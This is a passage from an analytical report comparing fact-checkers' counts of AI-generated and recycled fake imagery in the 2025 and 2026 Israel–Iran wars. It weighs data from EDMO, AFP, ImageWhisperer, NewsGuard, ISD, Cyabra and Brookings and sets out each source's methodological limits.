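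Most of the material came from Fact Check Explorer, Google's searchable database of fact-checks. The researchers searched it for "Israel" or "Iran" in 17 languages, removed results that weren't about the war and split up articles that dealt with several fakes. That left 534 international fact-checks. They added 58 from two Israeli groups, FakeReporter and Bodkim, whose work wasn't in the database. An outside coder then sorted every fact-check according to written rules, and the researchers verified a sample. (The Jerusalem Post gives the number of languages as 17, but that is how many the researchers searched. Ring, in *Ballistic Fakes*, an English summary of the study, gives 15.)

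A fact-check could fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to far more than 100.

| What the fact-checkers found | Share of the 534 international fact-checks |
|---|---|
| Wrong date | 76% |
| Misleading context or framing | 71% |
| Wrong place | 63% |
| Made with AI | 20% |
| Completely invented claim | 15% |
| Edited without AI | 5% |
| Impersonation | 2% |

The study puts 88% of the fact-checks in at least one of the first three categories, while the Post reported that "more than 70%" of the false content was real material out of context. The two figures are compatible because the study's out-of-context material includes AI fakes, while the Post's figure covers only real material. The study counted 470 fact-checks on out-of-context material and 105 on AI, which is 41 more than the total, so at least 41 must be in both groups. An AI picture from May reposted as news in June,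 for example, would belong in both. About 27% of the AI items had circulated before the war, including images showing the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, destroyed. Out-of-context items that did not involve AI accounted for between 68% and 80% of the sample.

China was the most common source of misplaced footage, with 41 fact-checks, ahead of Israel with 27. For example, footage of a 2015 firefighting drill in China was presented as an Iranian attack on the oil refinery in Haifa. Video game footage accounted for 14 fact-checks.

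Old videos with new captions were several times as common as AI fakes in this war. Ring calls AI the war's "leading tool for disinformation production and manipulation", which is true if the comparison is with editing by hand, found in only 5% of the fact-checks.

Videos made up 73% of the 105 AI items, and still pictures made up the rest. The well-known AI images of the Gaza war had all been stills, so this was a change in what people could fake. Even so, plenty of old war videos were still available, and AI featured in only 17% of the fact-checks of videos, compared with 41% of those of pictures.

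The study's most quoted result is that 90% of the AI items served Iran's side. Of all the false content, 72% served Iran and 24% served Israel. The coder judged who could benefit from each item, which doesn't establish who made it or why. The Post nevertheless introduced the study as evidence of disinformation "spread by Iran using artificial intelligence". Iran International's *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025) has a more accurate headline, because "favored" describes who benefited. Some of the items will have come from Iranian state media, which certainly shared AI fakes, but others may be the work of people looking for clicks.

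The 20% figure could be too high or too low. Yasur and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks of the same viral fakes, such as the pictures of downed jets, may have inflated the AI share. But fact-checkers may also have skipped some good synthetic videos, because these take more work to expose than old clips, which a reverse image search can often identify within minutes. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

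The AI share also depends on which organisations are counted. Misbar, in Jordan, published a quarter of the 534 fact-checks. The two Israeli groups covered the same twelve days, but AI fakes made up six of FakeReporter's 38 fact-checks and none of Bodkim's 20, because Bodkim concentrated on false claims by politicians and the news media. Adding both groups to the international sample lowers the AI share slightly, to 19%.

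The study also stopped at the ceasefire, but fact-checkers kept publishing after it. The study includes 24 fact-checks by BOOM, while BOOM's *Iran Israel Conflict Drives Misinformation Surge In June 2025* (2025) counts 32 on the conflict for the whole month. These limitations are unlikely to explain the difference from the Gaza figures, because the study's AI share would have to be off by a factor of about six to match BOOM's 3% for October 2023.

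### EDMO's record

EDMO's count for June 2025 covers 1,502 fact-checks from 31 organisations. Of these, 212 (14%) were about the war between Israel and Iran, more than any other topic. Across all topics, 147 (10%) dealt with AI-generated content, a record at the time.

It would be easy to combine these two figures and conclude that 10% of the war's fakes were AI-made, or even that 147 of the 212 were. Neither follows. The 147 include a picture of the activist Greta Thunberg drinking a cocktail on a boat bound for Gaza, a supposed affair between the French and Ukrainian presidents, and Latvian doctors who seemed to say on television that Covid vaccines had killed people. EDMO doesn't state how many concerned the war. (By coincidence, the network also published 147 fact-checks on Ukraine that month.)

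EDMO attributed the record to the war, but a rough calculation suggests that the war may be only part of the explanation. If one in five of EDMO's 212 fact-checks about the war dealt with AI fakes, as in the Israeli study, that would be about 42. The other 105 AI fact-checks would then make up 8% of the 1,290 fact-checks on other subjects. On those assumptions, the war raised the overall AI share from about 8% to 10%. The war's contribution could easily have been larger, since European fact-checkers may have seen more AI fakes of the war than the organisations in the Israeli sample did. The two samples also overlap, because AFP and the Spanish organisation Newtral contributed to both.

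The headline about AI leading the charge is based on a different result. EDMO asked its members which false stories had circulated most widely in the EU, and AI videos of the war came first. This ranking reflects the fact-checkers' own reports of how widely stories spread, so AI fakes could still have been a minority of the items they checked.

### Views and false claims

About a week into the war, BBC Verify reported that three AI videos had together collected more than 100 million views across several platforms, according to BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content*. The best-known AI picture of the Gaza war, which showed a father with five children in front of rubble, had reached hundreds of thousands of people. Views aren't the same as people, but the gap is so wide that the most popular AI fakes almost certainly had a much bigger audience in the June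 2025 war than in the Gaza war. The figure for the three videos can't be compared in the same way with BBC Verify's 2026 figure of hundreds of millions, because the 2026 figure covered all the AI fakes it had examined.

By 26 June, two days after the ceasefire, NewsGuard had listed 26 false claims about the war and 78 websites that had spread them. AFP had reported 51 such websites on 20 June. NewsGuard's list is sometimes hard to compare with other counts because many of the claims had nothing to do with AI. One was that Netanyahu had fled to Greece, based on a flight map that showed his official plane heading there. The plane's only passenger was Israel's ambassador. Another was that an Iranian strike had killed the commander of Israel's navy. NewsGuard was tracking claims from Iranian state-affiliated sources, so its list would have missed the video of the Evin gates.

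### What seemed to explain it at the time

EDMO wrote in July 2025 that it was "still unclear" why AI content had increased so much, but thought the likely reason was that realistic AI videos had become easy and cheap to make. The forensics company GetReal Security linked several of the fakes to Google's new video generator, Veo 3. EDMO added that a shortage of real footage may have contributed, partly because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of where missiles had hit.

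Factnameh's experience on the first day fits the second suggestion. When Israel bombed Tehran on 13 June, Factnameh's fact-checkers expected the usual old images with new captions but found none. Residents had posted so much real footage that there was little need for anything else. Instead, some people wrongly insisted that a genuine photo of a body in the rubble came from Syria. The wave of AI fakes began within a day, after Iran had struck back, and most of them showed Israel. In the Israeli study, 81% of the AI items that named a location were set in Israel and 17% in Iran.

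But Iran's supporters had an obvious reason to want pictures of a ruined Tel Aviv, however much real footage there was. Iran also cut off most of its internet access from 18 June, which should have made real footage scarce there too, yet AI fakes set in Iran remained a small minority. Some fakes had also circulated despite the many genuine videos from Tehran. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a TikTok video of the supposed damage in Iran on 13 June, which had hundreds of thousands of views. DW's fact-checkers recognised it as AI-generated because it showed a suspiciously clean teddy bear and firefighters who stood perfectly still and then vanished.

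## How many AI fakes were counted in the 2026 war?

The fullest counts from the first month of the 2026 war each total between 100 and 200 or so AI fakes, or fact-checks of them. Those numbers are small for what researchers were calling an avalanche, though none of the counts is complete. View totals are in the hundreds of millions or higher, but the most quoted one, a billion views, also covers many posts that had nothing to do with AI.

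### Distinct fakes

Thompson and Cardia counted more than 110 distinct fakes over two weeks, or about eight a day. The fakes included scenes of Israelis screaming as explosions tear through Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead and American soldiers protesting against the war. According to The Decoder, the journalists noticed that people usually film real combat from far away and at night, while the fakes looked more like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles. They may have missed less dramatic fakes, because a grainy fake of a distant flash would be much harder to spot. The true number was almost certainly higher than their count, and perhaps several times as high.

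Counting fact-checks, by contrast, can overstate the number of fakes, because several organisations may check the same one. In early March, an AI-generated image circulated that showed a strike on a painting of an Iranian aircraft on the ground. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* names six other organisations that examined the image, including AFP and India Today. With SEE Check's own article, that makes at least seven fact-checks of one image.

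### Fact-checks

According to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the war by 1 April. Between a fifth and a quarter of them, or roughly 100 to 125, involved AI. AFP called its rate of debunking "never before seen in such a crisis", but that rate covers all the debunks, not only those involving AI. AFP publishes in many languages, so some of the 500 may well deal with the same fake.

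EDMO's count is bigger, but it covers AI fakes on all topics, not just the war. In March 2026, 34 organisations in its network published 1,690 fact-checks, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). Of these, 665 (39%) were about the war and 338 (20%) were about AI-made or AI-altered content. The 338 include fact-checks of deepfakes of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's opposition leader, and of AI images that exaggerated a seizure of Ukrainian cash and gold by the Hungarian authorities.

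February's figures allow a rough estimate of the AI share for the war alone. That month, AI made up about 17% of fact-checks across all topics. If the same share applied to the 1,025 March fact-checks that weren't about the war, they would account for about 174 of the 338 AI fact-checks. The other 164 would be about the war, or about 25% of the 665 war fact-checks. That is close to AFP's figure, but AFP belongs to the network, so the two results aren't fully independent. Even if all 338 had been about the war, 327 of the war fact-checks (49%) would have dealt with something other than AI.

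The highest share comes from the Indian news site The Quint. Its *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that nearly half of the claims the site had checked by the 26th day of the war used AI-made visuals, but doesn't give the number of claims. The Quint's fact-checkers, who also covered Ukraine and Gaza, noticed fewer old and unrelated clips this time.

The Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star's *AI fakes and recycled footage fuel disinformation surge in US-Israel war* documents 64 false Facebook posts about the war, posted between 28 February and 6 March. Of these, 22 (34%) were AI-generated or deepfakes, including one with 86,000 views that showed missiles falling on an American city.

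Factnameh, a fact-checking group that covers Iran, published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, does not state in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* what share of these involved AI, and some were investigations of military events or studies of social media. ASL19 writes that manipulated content had a far greater volume and reach than in earlier conflicts. This is the impression of people who know the subject well, but it can't be confirmed from the 92 items.

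ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers a worldwide sample from Google's database of fact-checks, which the Israeli Internet Association also used for the June 2025 war. It merges fact-checks of the same claim, so the painted aircraft should appear only once. For March it contains 943 claims from 40 organisations, and 313 of the claims (33%) involved AI. Like EDMO's figure, this covers all topics. Military conflict was the largest topic, with 352 claims, but the report doesn't separate Iran from other wars.

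### NewsGuard's list of false claims

NewsGuard counted for longer than anyone else here. The Quint reported that it had found 50 false claims about the war after 25 days. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) listed 151 by 28 August, and Marchl and colleagues had raised the total to 169 by 13 November.

The fact-checkers describe a change during the war from misrepresented photos and videos to AI-made imagery. Few other fact-checkers have said how the mix changed. They publish no percentages and don't say when the change happened. The full list is available only under licence. The public page shows three examples, which are too few to calculate a share from but do show why the claims are hard to sort.

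The first is a photo of an Iranian missile with an inscription dedicated to the victims of "Epstein Island". The missile was real, but someone had used an AI tool to add the inscription. Another false claim was that a real video of Netanyahu joking about rumours of his death was AI-generated. That claim is about AI but involves no AI fake. NewsGuard says such accusations became more common, so even a published percentage of "AI-related" claims would need careful reading.

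The third example is the false story that Iranian missiles had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. NewsGuard traced a video used as evidence to June 2025 and a picture to June 2013. Full Fact also found an AI image of the ship on fire. The story drew on both recycled footage and AI fakes, as did the one about F-35 jets in the June 2025 war. A list of 169 claims could therefore cover many more than 169 fakes.

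### Hundreds of millions of views, or a billion?

BBC Verify's total of hundreds of millions of views after about a week is the most useful figure for reach because it covers only AI fakes. Chopra reported that one AI video showing Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views on X about a day after it was posted.

The billion comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Its *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two groups of X accounts that promoted one another's posts. Analysts first noticed some of the accounts in X's recommended feed, then traced who reposted whom and compared usernames, locations and the dates on which accounts had bought verification. One group of 23 accounts collected 772 million views between 28 February and 27 March, and the other, of 18 accounts, collected 370 million.

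Those are views of the groups' war posts in general. The larger group's most viewed post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the smaller group's was about Netanyahu's supposed death. Each had more than 16 million views. An AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv reached 11 million, but it was labelled as AI-generated, so it is doubtful whether it counts as an AI fake. ISD gives only "millions of views" for the unlabelled AI videos, which showed things like captured American soldiers and downed jets. It also thinks the networks probably inflated their own numbers.

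Some coverage blurred the distinction between the network's total views and the views of its AI posts. AFP wrote of a network "posting AI content" that had amassed more than a billion views, which is correct but easy to misread. ISD's *Iran war highlights dangers of AI-generated media* (2026), a short notice about an Associated Press report, attributes the billion views to posts with AI-generated content. The full study, published two weeks later, doesn't support that.

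The often-quoted figure of 145 million views on TikTok and other platforms comes from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting disinformation and so has the same commercial interest as Sensity. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), dated 9 March, attributes the views to a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign in the first week of the war and also mentions more than 37,000 pieces of "AI-generated or manipulated narratives".

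Cyabra's later account, *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, is hard to reconcile with this. There, Cyabra reports that the 145 million views took "under two weeks" and describes the 37,000 items as posts that fake accounts generated or amplified, with 18 million "potential views". Perhaps the 18 million covers only the fake accounts and the 145 million covers everyone who shared the material, but Cyabra doesn't explain the difference. TPS-IL's *Iran War and AI fuel fake images* (2026) attributes all 145 million views to TikTok accounts, though Cyabra put TikTok's share at 72%. A second investigation, which ran to 23 March, added 40 million views for 47 accounts that posted videos of American funerals, weeping soldiers and grieving children.

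Cyabra's examples are more convincing than its totals. Some captions still contained what looked like the instructions for the AI tool. On 15 March one account published seven videos within a minute, all apparently made from the same instruction. Anyone counting distinct fakes would have to decide whether to count those as seven or one.

It would be wrong to add up the BBC's, ISD's and Cyabra's totals, because the same video could be in all three.

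### Why the AI share runs from a fifth to a half

| Who counted | What they counted | Period in 2026 | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | Debunks about the war | 28 February to 1 April | Over 500 | 20–25% |
| EDMO | Fact-checks on all topics | March | 1,690 | 20% |
| ImageWhisperer | Claims on all topics | March | 943 | 33% |
| The Daily Star | False Facebook posts about the war | 28 February to 6 March | 64 | 34% |
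| Full Fact | Videos and images about the war | To 13 March | 23 | 35% |
| The Quint | Claims about the war | First 26 days | Not given | Nearly 50% |

Much of the spread probably comes from what each team chose to count. Full Fact's 23 items were all videos or images. Of the 943 claims in the ImageWhisperer sample, 238 (25%) are AI-generated images, AI-generated videos or deepfakes. About 250 others are invented news, quotes, statistics or conspiracy theories, which may not involve a picture. Without those, the AI share rises to 34%, almost exactly Full Fact's figure. AFP and EDMO also check statements and rumours, which could explain why their shares are lower.

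The count also depends on the definition of AI. ImageWhisperer's 313 "AI-involved" claims include 22 fabricated screenshots, 10 collages and 10 cases of altered text or labels, which people can easily make without AI. Leaving out those 42 lowers the AI-involved share from 33% to 29%. The sample includes only six AI-enhanced photos (real pictures sharpened with AI), so leaving them out barely changes the share. An AI program sorted the claims, and ImageWhisperer acknowledges that the program sometimes puts them in the wrong category.

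Some fakes are hard to classify under any scheme. PressOne.PH's *Facebook reel of supposed US Iran war footage* describes a video, viewed more than 400,000 times, that combined scenes from war games with an apparently AI-generated clip of a US Navy convoy. After a strike killed schoolchildren in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack. AFP judged the picture very likely AI-generated. The strike was real, so a researcher who counted only invented events would leave the picture out. It is an AI fake under the definition used here because it was presented as a photograph of the aftermath.

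Language and location probably help explain The Quint's high figure. Many of its examples were deepfakes of Indian ministers and generals who seemed to support Israel, and accounts based in Pakistan had shared several of them. A team in London or Madrid would see few of these. But being in South Asia can't be the whole explanation, since AI fakes made up only 34% of the count at The Daily Star in Bangladesh. The Quint may also have picked AI items more often, or classified a few wrongly. Its fact-checkers used several AI detectors, which they said "can't be fully trusted". One detector rated a genuine video of Netanyahu in a coffee shop as 96.9% AI-generated, though other tools disagreed.

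The best estimate seems to be that about a quarter of all fact-checks in the war's first month dealt with AI fakes. The share was probably about a third among fact-checks of false images and videos. The Quint's figure of one half is hard to assess without knowing how many claims the outlet checked, but it could well be right for the material its readers saw.

### Old footage in a new war

Recycled footage remained very common. In the ImageWhisperer sample for March, old pictures and videos presented as new were the largest category, with 208 claims. Another 119 claims concerned other material taken out of context. Together, these two categories made up 35% of the sample, compared with 25% for AI-generated images, AI videos and deepfakes. The sample covers all topics, but Full Fact's checks on the war show a similar pattern. Of the 17 viral posts for which Full Fact had published a full fact-check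 by 13 March, ten used real pictures or videos from elsewhere, and seven used images or videos that were AI-generated or otherwise digitally faked.

Some of the old footage was decades old, including a clip from the start of the Iraq war in 2003 that supposedly showed US bases in the Gulf under attack. Footage of football celebrations in Algiers, which Full Fact had already debunked when it was said to show Gaza, was presented as Iranian strikes on Tel Aviv. Footage of a Russian attack on Kyiv was presented as an Iranian drone strike on Bahrain. A video said to show a US airbase in Saudi Arabia "burnt to ashes" showed a port in Yemen in 2024, which Full Fact identified partly from a roof with "unicef" written on it.

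On 12 March, PolitiFact published *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), whose advice on spotting false war images began with recycled footage. Two weeks later, EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) still reported "a lot of real but old/unrelated content" with misleading captions, alongside a flood of AI videos.

The start of the war may have temporarily lowered the share of claims involving AI. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) contains 504 claims for 1 to 15 March, 38% more than in the previous period. Claims involving AI rose by only 19%, to 154. These figures imply that claims without AI rose by almost half and that the AI share fell from about 35% to 31%. People who want to post about a sudden, big event can find an old video of an explosion within seconds, so it makes sense that recycled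 clips came first.

Subtracting the counts for the first half of March from those for the whole month suggests that the AI share rose to about 36% in the second half. The figure is rough because ImageWhisperer compiled the monthly report partly from a later search. But the rise fits NewsGuard's description of a move towards AI imagery, and might explain why The Quint's fact-checkers, looking back after almost four weeks, remembered fewer old clips.

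### After the first weeks

The number of fact-checks about the war fell quickly after March. The figures for the following months come from EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem*, *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (all 2026).

| Month in 2026 | All fact-checks | On the war | On AI content, all topics |
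|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,690 | 665 (39%) | 338 (20%) |
| April | 1,644 | 174 (11%) | 236 (14%) |
| May | 1,558 | 44 (3%) | 175 (11%) |
| June | 1,361 | 18 (1%) | 210 (15%) |

The ceasefire took effect on 8 April, so much of the drop is unsurprising. If a quarter of the war fact-checks still involved AI, the network would have published about 44 on AI fakes of the war in April and four or five in June. AI content in general increased again in June, probably because of AI videos of supposed fans at the football World Cup, many of them sexualised. At most 18 of that month's 210 AI fact-checks can have been about Iran.

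EDMO suggested that AI content fell in April because there were fewer big events and OpenAI had discontinued Sora. It also pointed out that false stories tend to follow media coverage. Fact-checkers do too, since they have less reason to examine an old war video when few people are sharing it. The fall in the number of fakes may therefore have been smaller than the table shows, but a drop from 665 to 18 is too large to be explained mainly by reduced fact-checking.

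The worldwide sample shows a similar pattern. ImageWhisperer's count of claims about military conflict fell from 352 in March to 114 in April, while the AI share of all claims stayed at about a third. In May the whole sample shrank by 56%, to 379 claims, and the AI share was 25%, according to that month's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (ImageWhisperer, 2026). A fall that large across every topic might partly reflect how many fact-checks the database search returned.

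People's need for verification seems to have peaked even earlier. X's chatbot Grok mentioned Factnameh in 560 replies by 8 April, 361 of them in the first two days of the war. Many of these replies dealt with real footage from Minab, so the count reflects confusion more than the number of fakes.

EDMO's four months don't cover the period after the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, but NewsGuard's list does, and it continued to grow, but slowly. NewsGuard added two false claims a day in the first 25 days, about two every three days from then until 28 August, and about one every four days from late August to mid-November. The average for the spring and summer could hide a jump in July, when the fighting resumed.

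## Was the 2026 wave larger once the length of the war and the general rise of AI are allowed for?

Fact-checkers in EDMO's network published about 21 articles a day on the Iran war in March 2026, compared with about 23 a day on the war between Israel and Hamas in October 2023. By this measure, the 2026 war brought no more false content per day than the start of the Gaza war, but more of it was AI-made. Perhaps five of the 21 daily articles were about AI fakes, up from fewer than one in October 2023. But AI content was also spreading in every other subject, and its share of all EDMO's fact-checks had reached 20% in January 2026, weeks before the first strikes.

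### Fact-checks per day

EDMO's calendar months cover different numbers of days of each war, and the number of organisations answering its monthly questionnaire also varies. The 18 days for June 2025 run from Israel's first strikes to the end of the month.

| Month | Days | Fact-checks on the war | Per day | Organisations | Per organisation per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, March 2022 | 31 | 959 | 31 | 20 | 10.8 |
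| Gaza, October 2023 | 25 | 573 | 23 | 35 | 4.6 |
| Israel–Iran, June 2025 | 18 | 212 | 12 | 31 | 2.7 |
| Iran, March 2026 | 31 | 665 | 21 | 34 | 4.4 |

EDMO called false content about the 2026 war "one of the largest disinformation phenomena ever detected in the EU". That is about right, but the invasion of Ukraine kept fact-checkers far busier than any of the later wars did.

The last days of March 2026 were probably quieter than the first, which pulls the average down. In ImageWhisperer's worldwide sample, 253 of the 352 claims about military conflict in March came from the first half of the month. If EDMO's articles were spread in the same way, the first 25 days of March would have had about 24 a day, almost the same as October 2023. The June 2025 count covers 18 days, six of them after the ceasefire. Even if all 212 articles had appeared during the 12 days of fighting, the average would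 be only 18 a day.

The 2026 wave also ended sooner. In November 2023, the second month of the Gaza war, EDMO's network published 349 articles on the conflict, or 12 a day. In April 2026, it published 174 on Iran, or six a day. Over the first two calendar months, the Gaza war had 922 fact-checks and the Iran war 839, although the Iran figure covers six more days. The ceasefire of 8 April must explain part of the difference.

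Fact-checkers closer to the fighting may have had a different experience. According to Nordot's *Israel-Palestine*, nearly 20 members of the Arab Fact-Checkers Network published about 1,000 fact-checks on the Gaza war by 28 October 2023. That is about 45 a day, twice EDMO's rate, even though little more than half as many organisations contributed. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, when missiles were landing in several Arab countries.

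AFP, however, reported a record, with 500 debunks in 33 days, or about 15 a day. This could be because AFP put more people on this war than on earlier ones, even though the European network's total output was about the same as in 2023.

The number of AI fakes per day can only be estimated, because EDMO doesn't count them separately for each war. At most 3% of BOOM's fact-checks on Gaza in October 2023 concerned AI images or deepfakes. The same share of EDMO's 573 fact-checks would be at most 17, or 0.7 a day. For June 2025, the Israeli Internet Association's share of 20% gives about 42, or 2.3 a day. The estimate for March 2026 was 164, or 5.3 a day.

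Fact-checkers probably published seven or eight times as many checks a day on AI war fakes in March 2026 as in October 2023, and a little more than twice as many as in June 2025. The daily total of war fact-checks hardly changed between October 2023 and March 2026, so the increase over that period came from a higher AI share. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the daily total rose by about 80%, while the AI share rose only from about 20% to 25%, so most of that increase came from a bigger war with more false content of every kind.

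### How much fact-checkers can write

Fact-checking teams are small and can write only a limited number of articles a month, so similar numbers of fact-checks don't prove similar amounts of false content. EDMO's members published an average of 50 articles each on all topics in March 2026, compared with 48 in January and 54 in October 2025, when no new war had begun.

The network covered the Iran war partly by writing less about other subjects. It published 1,253 articles in February, hardly any of which can have been about the war, since the war began on the last day of the month. In March it published 1,025 articles on other subjects.

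The number of fact-checks from the Indian fact-checker BOOM also stayed almost the same while the mix of subjects changed. BOOM (2023) published 94 fact-checks in October 2023, more than two-thirds of them on Gaza. In June 2025 it published 92, about a third of them on Israel and Iran.

If twice as many false posts had circulated in March 2026 as in October 2023, EDMO's total might therefore have been about the same. Chopra reports that the volume of fakes has "largely outpaced" what professional fact-checkers can verify, and that claims they have already debunked keep coming back. This would tend to make the counts understate growth, but fact-checkers were also stretched in October 2023, so it is hard to say by how much.

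The limit isn't completely fixed, either. In March 2022, 20 organisations managed 81 articles each. They may have worked much harder than usual, or the network's first members may have been its most productive.

Some places also have far fewer fact-checkers than others. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Israeli Internet Association found real-time fact-checking in Israel insufficient during the June 2025 war, even though most of that war's AI fakes with a named location were set there.

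These limits should affect the AI share less, because a team that can check only half of what it sees will miss old clips as well as AI fakes. The share becomes unreliable if fact-checkers prefer to check one kind, for instance because readers are curious about AI videos.

### AI was rising before the war

EDMO attributed its record AI share of 10% in June 2025 to the war between Israel and Iran. The share was again 10% in July, after the fighting had stopped, and the fakes were now pictures of Donald Trump with Jeffrey Epstein and of a violinist in a Nazi concentration camp, according to EDMO's *From Spain to Poland, disinformation on migrants overflows Europe in July* (2025). This suggests that the war was not the main cause of the June record.

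New records followed in the autumn. EDMO's *La désinformation générée par l'IA bat un nouveau record en octobre* (2025) lists the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU in October. Three were AI-made: scenes of Hurricane Melissa, videos of the Louvre robbery, and a picture of Zelensky in platform shoes. In November, AI images of weeping or surrendering Ukrainian soldiers were among the top four, according to EDMO's *La désinformation pro-russe et xénophobe recourt de plus en plus à l'IA* (2025). EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026) reports another record for December.

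| Month | All fact-checks | On AI content | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% |
| July 2025 | 1,483 | 152 | 10% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% |
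| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

(October's 12% was a record at the time, so the share in August and September can't have been higher.)

January's 20% came from many events. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) mentions AI fakes about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, killings by immigration agents in Minneapolis, farmers' protests in the EU, a train accident in Spain and heavy snow in Kamchatka. Mass protests in Iran were another subject, and people were already making AI videos of Iranian crowds, often for money, well before the war began.

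In February the share fell to 17%. AI pictures that placed politicians beside Epstein were the most common theme that month, along with fakes about Ukrainian athletes at the Winter Olympics, according to EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026). After the war began, AI fact-checks rose from 211 in February to 338 in March, an increase of 60%. February has three fewer days than March, so the increase per day was smaller, at 45%.

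March differed little from January, though. It had 13 more AI fact-checks, or 4% more. The war took up 39% of the network's output in March, but it raised the AI share only to the level already reached in January, during a month of scattered crises.

A simple way to allow for the general rise is to draw a straight line through the seven monthly figures for AI's share of Europe's fact-checks from June 2025 to February 2026, and extend it to March. The line gives 19%, and the actual share was 20%. On this reading, the war added almost nothing to the AI share.

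But the same line would have reached 22% by June, when the actual share was 15%. The general rise had clearly stopped by April. If it had already stopped in February, the war may have pushed the share back up in March. The estimate of the war's own AI share depends on which month's AI share is assumed for the March fact-checks on other subjects. January's 20% would leave about 134 of the 338 AI fact-checks for the war, or 20% of the war fact-checks, while April's 14% would leave about 191, or 29%. The estimate of 164, or 25%, uses February's share, which lies between the two and comes from the nearest month without a war, so it still seems the most reasonable guess.

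### A second look with a worldwide sample

ImageWhisperer, a verification service connected with the online-research trainer Henk van Ess, has similar figures from outside Europe. AI was involved in 252 of the 883 claims in its January sample (29%) and in 33% of claims in March. The share had already moved by more than those four percentage points before the war, from 25% in the two weeks to 9 February to about 35% in the period just before it began.

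The AI share fell four points, to 31%, in the first half of March, as other claims rose faster than AI ones. A drop of that size is well within the sample's normal swings, so it is safer to conclude only that the AI share didn't jump when the war began.

The number of claims is even less stable than the share. ImageWhisperer reported 347 claims for the first half of May, down from 1,613 in the previous period. Fact-checkers worldwide can't have cut their output by 78% in a fortnight, so most of the drop must come from how the sample was put together. ImageWhisperer has to query Google's database with search terms because the full list can't be downloaded. One of its roughly 75 searches is for "deepfake", which probably raises the AI share somewhat. English-language results also take priority.

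The database may also be changing. It relies on ClaimReview, labels that fact-checkers add to their articles so that computers can read them. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Google had stopped showing these labelled fact-checks as special results in its main search. Fact-checkers can still add the labels but have less reason to. If some have stopped, later samples will be less complete than the Israeli study's sample for June 2025.

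### The AI share of two wars with Iran

About a fifth of the fact-checks in the Israeli study of the June 2025 war concerned AI. AFP's figure for 2026 is between a fifth and a quarter. Taken at face value, these shares suggest that AI was at most slightly more prominent in the 2026 war, although AI tools had improved for another nine months.

AFP's figure is a range and covers one agency, while the Israeli sample combines fact-checks from several organisations. The most active contributors to that sample were Misbar, AFP, Newschecker in India and Teyit in Turkey, according to Iran International. A change in the AI share between the two could therefore partly reflect differences in what Misbar and AFP choose to check. Even if both had been random samples from the same pool, chance could move a 20% share in a sample of 534 fact-checks by more than three points either way.

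A better comparison would use AFP's own share for June 2025 or apply the Israeli method to March 2026, but there doesn't seem to be a published figure for either.

Each war can be roughly compared with other news at the time. In June 2025, about 20% of the fact-checks on the war involved AI, compared with perhaps 8% of EDMO's fact-checks on everything else. In March 2026, the figures were about 25% and 17%. AI's share was therefore about two and a half times as high for the war as for other subjects in 2025, and about one and a half times as high in 2026. These ratios mix samples and depend on the estimates above, so they could easily be off. But they suggest that the earlier war was more unusual for its time, which lends some support to the people who called it the first AI war.

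### Community Notes about AI

Brookings calculated the share of all Community Notes on X that contained at least one term connected with AI. Volunteers write these notes, so the measure doesn't depend on how many articles professionals can write. The data X publishes includes every note, even the large majority that never appear under a post.

The share of notes that mentioned AI was 1.5% around the 2024 US election. By the time of the study, it had stayed around 7–8% for about two months. If the roughly 5,000 AI notes written since the start of the war made up 7–8% of the total, volunteers wrote about 60,000 notes in the same period that didn't mention AI.

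The timing agrees with EDMO's figures. AI notes were already increasing before the war, with surges after the terrorist attack at Sydney's Bondi Beach in December 2025 and after the violence involving immigration agents in Minnesota. Brookings describes the growth on X as part of a broader rise over several months. The war then brought a record number of AI notes, but the share stayed roughly level.

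The search terms are the weakest part. Brookings drew up the list with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and some of the terms have other meanings. "Palm", included because Google once had a language model called PaLM, would also match a note about Dubai's Palm Jumeirah island or the palm of a hand. "Claude", "bard" and "bots" have everyday uses too, and "ai" is a common Italian word meaning "to the". The list would also probably miss French or Spanish notes that use the abbreviation "IA", because the published terms are all English.

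These errors make the exact level of 7–8% doubtful. They affect the increase less, because a note about a palm tree would have matched in 2024 as well. They could explain a fivefold rise only if false matches, such as notes about bots, palms or men called Claude, had also become far more common.

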